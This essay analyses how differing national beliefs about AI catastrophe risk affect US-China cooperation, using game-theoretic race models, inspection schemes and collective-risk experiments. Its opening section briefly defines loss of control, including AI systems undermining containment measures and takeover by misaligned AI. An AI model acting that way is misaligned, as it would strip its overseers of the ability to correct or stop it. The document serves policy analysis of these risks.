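# How National Disagreement About AI Risk Affects Cooperation Between States

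## The argument that a shared danger should bring rival states together

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which can handle a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to doing scientific research. Companies in the United States and China lead its development, and Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) call the two countries the world's leading AI powers in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The two governments are also strategic rivals. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and both countries spend heavily to strengthen their AI industries.

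Researchers in both countries warn that the same technology could cause a catastrophe that borders would not contain. Many writers conclude that even rival states have enough reason to cooperate in preventing it, because it would harm them all. This is known as the shared-interest argument. Its supporters can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety while aiming missiles at each other. Whether the argument holds for AI depends a good deal on what governments believe about the danger, which varies from one government to another.

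The danger is usually loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that experts disagree about both its likelihood and its severity. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them and people passively handing over control.

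The related term "takeover" means the lasting seizure of decisive power, but it doesn't specify who seizes it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussions of losing control typically concern takeover by capable, misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals at odds with what people want. A state, a company or a small group could also take over by using AI systems that obey it perfectly.

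### Four premises

Written out in full, the shared-interest argument has four premises:

1. The catastrophe would harm every state, including the one that caused it.
2. Each government believes this.
3. Each government believes that racing (pressing on with development at a known risk) makes the catastrophe more likely than pausing (halting development for safety).
4. Each government believes that its rival believes the same.

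People who make this argument conclude that rival states have good reason to hold back together, and that they will. They usually state only the first premise, that the danger is shared, before drawing this conclusion.

Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and it supports only the "good reason" half. Governments' actions depend on their risk perception, meaning what their decision-makers believe, rightly or wrongly, about how likely, how bad and how avoidable a harm is. Without premise 2, governments don't respond to the danger even if it is real. For example, a government that expects a runaway system to hurt only the country that built it has little reason to give anything up. Without premise 3, a government can fear the catastrophe and continue anyway, perhaps because it thinks its own careful laboratories are the best protection against a careless rival. Premise 4 is about second-order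 beliefs, meaning what one state thinks another state believes. Two governments could both be frightened enough to pause and still race because each thinks the other is willing to take the risk.

A government can recognise the danger from AI and still not think it large enough to outweigh what it would lose by holding back. The scholar Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation, so states that want to survive ought to remove it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) favour cooperation and accept that such a threat endangers every nation, but in *The Manhattan Trap* they show why the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and estimates a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China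 will build superintelligence instead and become militarily dominant, which it considers exactly as bad as loss of control. The United States therefore builds, because it sees a smaller chance of disaster in building than in holding back.

If the example also assumes that a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of losing control, holding back would cut the risk to humanity from 10% to 2%. The United States would still build, because holding back would also leave an 18% chance of a defeat it fears as much as losing control. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

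### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard names for these situations. In the tables below, State A's score comes first and State B's second. The ranking of each state's scores matters much more than their size.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

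In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing; if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both pausing. This happens even if both know that a joint pause would be better. Much of the incentive to race comes from the winner's advantage, which is how much better off a state is if it wins the race than if its rival does.

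| Trust game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a trust game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side prefers that both pause but will race if it expects the other to race. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If state A believes that state B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better for A when *p* is above one third.

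| Harmony game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The harmony game is the trust game with the two lowest scores swapped. Joining a race is now worse for a state than letting its rival race alone, for instance because a second project adds more danger than it removes. Each state does best by pausing whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

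When only its first premise is stated, the shared-interest argument seems to describe a harmony game. Its more careful defenders say that states are in a trust game, while advocates of racing say they are in a prisoner's dilemma. This uncertainty predates AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition between states as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

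The size of the danger can move players from one situation to another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. But governments can respond only to the danger they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. Suppose A has the scores of the trust game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does, and if A understands this, it will race too. One unconvinced government is therefore enough to start a race that the other did not want. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, present a model that also has a harmony region. They say that states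 act on perception rather than reality, but they give both players the same cost of catastrophe and leave differing beliefs to later work.

### The case for a trust game

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people already assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that three dangers follow. First, a rival that expects its nuclear deterrent to become useless has a motive to attack the data centres before that happens. Second, an advantage that large implies a very fast jump in capability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a system able to defeat the great powers' armies would also threaten its owner if it escaped control.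 Third, whoever commanded the system within the winning state could overpower the rest of that state, which could end liberal democracy in the United States.

If both governments recognize the danger, each prefers that nobody builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give a state a score of 10 if both states pause, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. (Their printed table matches these scores only if the column player's score comes first. In the usual order it would be a harmony game, in which each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.) With these scores, a state should pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will pause. They therefore think that inspections to check compliance could be effective even if they were far from perfect.

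This argument is strong against its intended target, people who believe in decisive military advantage, because they have to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would do nothing. It is much weaker as a prediction about governments, because it relies on premises 2, 3 and 4, which are built into the phrase "well informed" without evidence for any of them. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they close by naming "mutual understanding of the dangers" as part of the remaining challenge. A government could accept everything they say about military advantage and still trust its own engineers to keep control. It could also be unconcerned about the third danger, the concentration of power at home, if it fears foreign domination instead.

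Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more gradually, starting from the scores an advocate of racing would give and revising them in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
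| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Count the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | In between |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Trust game |

The first revision is based on five risks: takeover by misaligned AI, a person or group using obedient AI to dominate the world, preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up to collapse, and a gradual drift of power from people to AI systems. Solving technical alignment would remove only the first risk. The second revision is based on doubts about how much the leader would gain. Progress may come in steps too small for any one to be decisive, and rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The third revision reflects what states could gain by agreeing on safety rules and checking that both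 sides keep them.

The shared danger contributes surprisingly little to this sequence. Making a joint race worse raises the stakes but leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. After the second revision, a state still never does worse by racing than by pausing. The last step changes the game, but a sceptic will object that it consists of the benefits of cooperation, when the dispute is over whether states can cooperate at all.

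A good reply is that a state racing alone can also lose control, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not include this in their scores, which count the risks of racing only when both states race. Lowering the score for racing alone by one more point, from 3 to 2, produces the trust game without the final step. Their argument is therefore stronger than it appears from their table, but it still requires a government to believe that it could lose control of its own project even if it raced alone and won. They state explicitly that cooperation is realistic "if the nations which lead in AI come to understand the risks". They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race.

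### Common ground in policy writing

Policy writers make a looser claim, that the powers already agree about the worst risks. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview for the US-based Brookings Institution shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Hass and Chan concentrate on terrorists and criminals. Chan says both countries are potential targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that working together on this "does not require broad trust". He proposes non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse, and an emergency hotline. He is probably right that these need little trust, because none of them would require either side to slow AI development. He also thinks neither government is likely to accept binding limits on its own capabilities. Agreement about terrorists is closer to a harmony game, and it is little evidence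 of whether the two governments would pause AI development.

Writing from Hong Kong, Wong (2026) argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that misaligned AI could threaten the human species, so both countries share a strong interest in preventing it, and humanity "has no choice but to come together". This argument goes directly from premise 1 to the conclusion. His practical proposals are more cautious. He wants a joint committee to agree on indicators of dangerous AI behaviour, and joint academic work on how to understand existential risk, which would hardly be necessary if the two sides already saw the danger the same way.

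A European example is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. It lists four risks that "nobody disputes": cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably control. Yet it also calls the fourth the most debated and the hardest to define. It correctly notes that South Korean and Chinese rules both single out models near a threshold of about 10²⁶ computing operations, and that governments increasingly want developers to test such models before release. But a government can require these tests while still racing rival states to develop AI as fast as possible.

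The most careful version of this argument comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They left out international declarations to see what each side tells its own public. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This is decent evidence that officials and companies in the two countries worry about similar things, or did in April 2024, before the repeal of President Biden's AI order. It doesn't show how likely either government thinks a catastrophe is. Two of the shared concerns they highlight, opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, are also far less serious than a catastrophe.

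A government can recognise the danger in general terms and still disagree with its rival about how likely it is, whether it can be controlled, and what a takeover would mean. One government may put the risk at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. A government that trusts its engineers to keep an advanced system under control will see much less reason to stop. One government may also think of a takeover as AI systems acting under no human's command, while the other thinks of it as its rival commanding those systems.

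## When states disagree about how likely or how bad a catastrophe is

Two governments can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or about how bad it would be compared with losing the race. The model by Roussel and colleagues is simple enough to show how large either difference must be to determine what a state does.

### The model

Two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. Each state faces three possible results. A safe win, in which it builds superintelligence first and keeps control, scores 1. A safe loss, in which its rival does so, scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe ruins both states and scores −C, where C is how bad the catastrophe is. The examples below set W to 1, so a safe loss scores 0.

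If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C, a state with a C of 1.5 is indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of catastrophe, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. In general, 1/(1 + C) is the highest chance of catastrophe a state would accept to escape certain defeat. A state with a C of 0.5 would accept up to 67%, and a state with a C of 3 would accept up to 25%.

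A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty (σ), or how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Higher uncertainty reduces the advantage of a lead or extra speed. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.2, even odds become about 2.12 to 1, a 68% chance of winning.

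The 0.15 is the amount of safety that a racing state gives up. If it wins, there is a 15% chance that the win turns into a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no such risk. Pausing here means halting temporarily and then developing with every precaution, so someone still wins even if both states pause.

For two equally capable states with σ at 0.2, these rules give the following chances.

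| A's choice | B's choice | A wins safely | B wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 57.7% | 32.1% | 10.2% |
| Pause | Race | 32.1% | 57.7% | 10.2% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% |

Suppose A expects B to pause. Racing then raises A's chance of a safe win by 7.7 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10.2 points. Pausing is better if 10.2 × C is at least 7.7, that is, if C is at least about 0.76.

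Now suppose A expects B to race. A already faces a 10.2% chance of catastrophe that it cannot prevent. By joining in, it adds 10.4 points to its chance of a safe win and only 4.8 points to the chance of catastrophe. It therefore needs a C of at least about 2.16 before it will pause anyway. (Both thresholds come from unrounded figures.)

For other values, let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *k* be 0.15/σ. The state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

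C ≥ W(1 − e^(−*k*))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^*k* − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" that these thresholds create. Safe Harmony roughly corresponds to the harmony game, Trust to the trust game and Preemption to the prisoner's dilemma, although Preemption also covers races that only one state wanted. If the states have equal capability and the same C, they are in Safe Harmony when C is above 2.16, in Trust when it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and in Preemption when it is below 0.76.

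The remaining world, Subversion, has no counterpart among those three games. The leading state pauses whatever its rival does, and the state behind races to overtake it. If both states have the same C, Subversion requires a capability gap. For example, a leader that would win 73% of the time when both states make the same choice will pause at any C if its rival pauses, because caution hardly threatens its lead. Once C reaches 0.70, it will pause even if its rival races. The state behind will pause if the leader pauses only once C reaches 1.57, and will pause whatever the leader does only once C reaches 3.63. If both have a C of 1.5, the leader pauses and the state behind races. Subversion probably also requires fierce rivalry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate model of risky technology races, finds that when rivalry is only moderate, the state behind does not use a risky technology unless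 it catches up.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they depend on σ. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, speed is worth more and the two thresholds for equal states rise to 1.59 and 8.86. States with a C of 1.5 would then race when they could otherwise have paused together. Across settings, there are still two thresholds, and a state needs to be much more worried to pause alone than to pause with others.

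### Two states with different views of the cost

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, so the cases below extend their model and are not results from their paper. Each state compares its own value of C with the thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16.

| A's C | B's C | What A thinks B's C is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both can pause |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both race |
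| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A pauses and B races |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Both race |

When both states hold 1.5 and know it, each scores 0.50 if both pause, 0.42 if it races alone, 0.20 if both race and 0.17 if it pauses alone. This is a trust game in which pausing is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to pause. Katzke and Futerman used more optimistic scores, which lowered that threshold to one in nine.

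If B holds 0.5 instead, it scores 0.53 by racing alone and 0.50 by pausing with A, so it races. A would have liked to pause with B, but once B races, A scores 0.20 by racing too and only 0.17 by pausing alone, so it also races. A fears catastrophe as much as before, but not enough to pause alone.

If A has a C of 3, it is worried enough to keep pausing while B races. By its own estimate, A then scores about 0.02, compared with 0.50 if B paused as well. B takes advantage of A's caution and wins 68% of the time, but A still does better than it would by racing, which would bring its score slightly below zero. The chance of catastrophe is also 10.2%, rather than the 15% it would be if A raced too. Still, it's hard to imagine a government defending such one-sided restraint at home for long. Two equally capable states with the same C could never end up in this position, but a difference in beliefs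 can produce it just as a capability gap can.

### A disagreement that does not exist

The last row of the table is the most troubling because A races even though the two states agree. Both hold 1.5, and either would pause if it trusted the other to pause. But A believes that B holds 0.5 and will therefore race, and A is not willing to pause alone.

B initially has no reason to race. If B thinks A shares its fears, it expects A to pause and pauses as well. Once B sees A racing, or realises how A views B, it races for the same reason A did. A had predicted this, so it takes B's racing as proof that it was right about B. Each scores 0.20 instead of the 0.50 it could have had, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15%.

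A does not have to be certain that B will race to make this mistake, but it does have to be more than 70% sure, because otherwise it would pause. Two states with a C of 3 would not have this problem, since each would pause whatever it expected the other to do. The problem affects only governments that are worried enough to want a joint pause but not worried enough to pause alone, which probably describes many of the governments that take the danger seriously.

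False beliefs have helped start arms races before, though mostly beliefs about a rival's strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, while the United States had 40. The American buildup continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

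Something similar could be happening with AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be racing a competitor it has partly imagined. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, takes the opposite view. Roussel and colleagues report that it cites the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plans are weak evidence of what a government believes about the danger, but a suspicious rival will notice them.

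A state can also overestimate its rival's concern. Suppose A holds 1.5, B holds 0.5, and A wrongly thinks that B shares its concern. A pauses, B races, and A does worse than it would have by racing. If A then learns what B thinks, it joins the race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10.2% to 15%. Better knowledge of each other's beliefs therefore helps when states underestimate each other's concern, but it can increase the danger when they overestimate it.

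### What a disagreement leaves to bargain over

A state that minds catastrophe less can still gain from an agreement. In the model, both states score higher when both pause than when both race, whatever their C. B, with a C of 0.5, scores 0.50 if both pause and 0.35 if both race. Once A has paused, however, B has no reason to keep its side of the bargain. It gains only 0.026 more by racing, so a reward worth about 3% of a safe win would be enough to hold it back. A, with a C of 1.5, gains 0.30 when a joint pause replaces a race, so it could easily provide that reward and still benefit.

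A would need to be able to tell whether B was really pausing, and to withhold the reward if it wasn't. The model also leaves out any losses from delay, and a government that badly wants the medical or economic benefits of AI soon would ask for a larger reward. Still, the shared-interest argument usually relies on both states fearing a catastrophe, whereas a deal of this kind requires only one to fear it, provided that state can offer the other something.

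It also matters which state has the doubts. In the earlier example, the leader has a 73% chance of winning. If it holds 0.5 and the state behind holds 2, each will pause if it expects the other to. If instead the leader holds 2 and the state behind holds 0.5, the leader pauses alone and its rival races. Doubts do much less damage to cooperation when they belong to a leader that is likely to win than when they belong to a state trying to catch up, so persuading the state that is behind may achieve more than persuading the leader.

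### Two states with different views of the odds

The analysis so far assumes that both states accept the 15% figure. Governments are at least as likely to disagree about that number, and the original model handles this badly. It uses the same 0.15 for the danger of racing and for the speed that racing gains. Lowering the risk therefore also makes racing less useful, so the C needed for a joint pause never rises above 1.5, however small the risk. A state with a C of 1.5 would join a pause to avoid a danger of one in a billion. In practice, governments that doubt the danger usually still accept that skipping safety work saves time.

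A better approach is to hold the speed gain fixed and let each state have its own estimate, *q*, of the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe. A state that races alone still wins 67.9% of the time. Its win is then worth 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −C with probability *q*, which averages 1 − *q*(1 + C). Pausing with its rival is worth 0.5. So the state pauses if

0.5 ≥ 0.679 × (1 − *q*(1 + C)),

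which rearranges to *q*(1 + C) ≥ 0.264.

Similar steps for a state that faces a racing rival give *q*(C + 1.56) ≥ 0.56. The table shows how quickly the required C rises as the perceived risk falls. The last column converts the C needed for a joint pause into the highest chance of catastrophe the state would accept to escape certain defeat.

| Perceived risk of racing | C needed to pause with a pausing rival | C needed to pause regardless | Highest risk accepted to escape defeat |
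|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.76 | 2.16 | 57% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 4.03 | 38% |
| 5% | 4.28 | 9.61 | 19% |
| 1% | 25.4 | 54.3 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 2,637 | 5,583 | 0.04% |

A state joins a pause if the risk of catastrophe it perceives is more than about a quarter of the highest risk it would accept to escape certain defeat. A government that perceives a 15% risk refuses only if it would accept a risk above 57% to escape defeat, so even a fairly reckless government can join. A government that perceives a 1% risk will race if it would accept a 5% risk to escape defeat, which doesn't sound reckless at all.

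Suppose two governments agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, both with a C of 1.5, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%. For the first, *q*(1 + C) is 0.375, well above the threshold. For the second it is 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the second government races and the first follows. To make up for the threefold difference in perceived risk, the second government would need a C nearly six times the 0.76 that is enough at 15%.

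Some people would reply that human extinction is so bad that C should be perhaps in the thousands, in which case even a risk of one in ten thousand is enough. This is the strongest defence of the shared-interest argument against sceptics about likelihood, but it requires governments to give extinction thousands of times the weight they give to the difference between victory and defeat. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers defeat exactly as bad as losing control, so its C is zero and it would join a pause only if the risk were at least 26.4%.

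Disagreement about likelihood concerns a matter of fact, so test results, accidents and better research can reduce it, but no experiment can settle how much worse extinction is than defeat. These calculations also assume that each government thinks its own project is exactly as dangerous as its rival's. That is doubtful, since governments tend to have more confidence in their own engineers.

### How other race models treat the danger

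An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers the case where no team considers catastrophe worse than defeat. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team scores 0 if there is a disaster and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if a rival succeeds. Enmity cannot go above 1, and at that level a rival's success also scores 0, so C, in the terms used above, is zero.

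"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with the greatest possible enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but it has no such incentive if it doesn't know either team's capability.

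Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy depends on how much luck is involved. In their model, the better-performing team is more likely to win but not certain to. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy if small leads nearly decide the race, and safer if they don't. They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and find that a careful state takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing another careful state. It gives up only part of its safety, whereas in the race between states with a C of 1.5 and 0.5 the careful state gives up all of it. They suggest that democracies may be the careful states, because they take more trouble to limit casualties in war. That is weak evidence about AI, where it isn't obvious which government would mind a disaster more.

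At RAND, a US research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to one comparison. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Let *g* be the difference between arriving first and arriving second, and *x* the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival raises the chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

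(0.5 − *x*) × *g* > *c*.

If *c* is larger, the game becomes a trust game, which the paper calls a coordination game. In the model above, a state that pauses alone has a 0.32 chance of winning. With *x* set to that value, *c* must exceed 18% of *g* for the game to be a trust game.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share one assessment of the danger, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation of their work. If each country has its own *c*, a race starts more easily in their model than in that of Roussel and colleagues. Once one country accelerates, both face their own *c* whatever the second one does, so *c* no longer affects the second country's decision and accelerating is always better. No country, however frightened, would stay cautious alone, so one unconvinced country is always enough to start a race. Cooperation can be easier in their longer version, in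 which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If AGI seems far away, what the countries earn along the way matters more than the final prize, and careful development may earn more. Two governments that disagree about catastrophe could then both hold back for commercial reasons.

The same cancelling of costs is the main result of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He looks at a race that is already under way, in which a state must decide whether to deploy AGI or let its rival do so. Call the value of AGI V, the cost of building it I, the chance that it is safe π and the damage of a catastrophe D. If the winner takes everything, then:

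- the leader receives πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower receives −(1 − π)D.

The leader is ahead by πV − I, which does not depend on D, the severity of a catastrophe. If I is 1 and π is 0.85, each state prefers to lead when V exceeds 1.18, whether a catastrophe would be mild or would end civilisation. But if D is 10, deploying is worth the risk in its own right only when V exceeds 2.94. Tan calls the range between 1.18 and 2.94 the "suicide region", because competition makes states deploy there at an expected loss. The region grows as D grows.

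On this account, convincing a government that the catastrophe would be worse achieves nothing. But Tan reaches that result by comparing leading with following when somebody is about to deploy either way, so a state that holds back gains no safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has a 32% chance of being first with a safe system, so a large enough C can still lead it to pause. The models differ on whether a careful state can affect the outcome once its rival is racing. Early in a race it plausibly can, and near the end it probably can't. If that is right, agreement about the danger matters much more before a race is well under way, which also fits the RAND model, where the countries choose at the start. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise suggests that adding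 cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan also considers a state that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. D then reappears in the comparison, as D × (π_self − π_rival). The worse such a state thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it deploys, which is the opposite of what the shared-interest argument predicts.

### Whether inspections can make up for disagreement

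The models above concern states that have not yet agreed to anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are proposed devices that would let AI chips prove how their owners are using them, ask when states would keep an agreement they had already made. They give a score of 1 to keeping it and 0 to both catastrophe and defeat. A state that cheats ends up in a race. If U is the value of winning that race, *d* the chance that it ends in catastrophe and *w* the cheat's chance of winning it, the agreement is stable when

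U × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

With U at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state stays in as long as *w* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that inspections built into the chips could expose a cheat long before its chances became that good. They are open about how much depends on U. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 0.56, and very few cheats would have to worry about odds that close to even. (They also say that no state would cheat if *d* is above 1/U. By their own formula this should be 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5.)

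Their formula, too, can take a separate *d* for each state. Suppose U is 1.5 and a state that cheats has a 70% chance of winning when inspections are slow. A state that puts the danger at 10% would score 0.945 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement, while a state that puts it at 1% would score 1.04 and cheats. If faster inspections cut the chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth at most 0.9, even to a state that sees no danger. Good inspections can therefore replace a shared view of the danger, as long as neither state values victory much more than the status quo.

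Even so, a state that sees no danger has little reason to sign an agreement, especially if it is ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer the leading state concessions in return for joining. These concessions resemble the reward for an unconvinced state described above, and they would have to come from the more worried government.

### Can a government have a probability?

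All these models treat a state as one person with one set of beliefs. But as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders think about uncertainty differently even within the same government. Roussel and colleagues add that a US administration faces an election every four years, so it may prefer policies that help it stay in power to policies that serve the country over decades.

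The models can account for part of this, because a state eventually races or pauses, and its *q* and C can stand for the views of whoever has the final say. An election or a reshuffle can then suddenly move a country across a threshold without any new evidence about AI. This makes cooperation harder than the examples suggest, because a rival has to guess the views of the next government as well as the present one. Division within a state also makes false disagreement more likely. If some officials in B call for caution and others for victory, A can find support for whatever it already believed, and a nervous A will pay more attention to the hawks.

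The models assume that leaders prefer some courses of action to others, and the numbers describe which preferences go together. Leaders don't have to calculate anything, which answers the related objection that no cabinet has ever agreed that the chance of catastrophe is 5% or that C is 4.28, though that is surely true. A minister who has never heard of C can still say whether they would accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to escape certain defeat.

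The objection is stronger when a government's views are vague as well as unstated. A state with a C of 4 would join a pause if it put the risk above 5.3%. But if its advisers can only say that the risk is between 1% and 15%, the model doesn't determine its choice. Two governments with the same evidence and fears could then choose differently, one pausing because the danger could be high and the other racing because nobody has shown that it is.

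## What experiments and earlier agreements show about cooperation against uncertain dangers

The shared-interest argument predicts that people will make sacrifices to prevent a disaster that would hurt all of them. Researchers have often tested this with small groups playing games for money, usually as a stand-in for climate negotiations. Unlike in an AI race, no player in these games gains from another's defeat, which makes cooperation easier. If groups still fail to cooperate, rival states will probably find it even harder.

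### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), players in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost the rest of their money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

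| Chance of loss | Groups that reached €120 | Average left per player if all pay €20 | Average left per player if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Players responded to the size of the risk, which is consistent with the shared-interest argument. When the risk was 10%, they were better off keeping their money. At 90%, paying left them with five times as much on average as keeping their money would have, yet half the groups fell slightly short of the target. Those groups had a clear target and an agreed figure for the danger, and no two governments have both for AI.

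### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about such a threshold affects cooperation. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but they were free to break their pledges.

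| What players did not know | Loss per player | Chips needed | Groups certain to be safe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 | 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | €10–20 | 150 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold | €15 | 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | €10–20 | 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm. Of the 20 groups that were unsure of the threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The best of these had a 20% chance, and all four lost. Players who were unsure of the threshold proposed higher targets than those who knew it, but bought about half as many chips.

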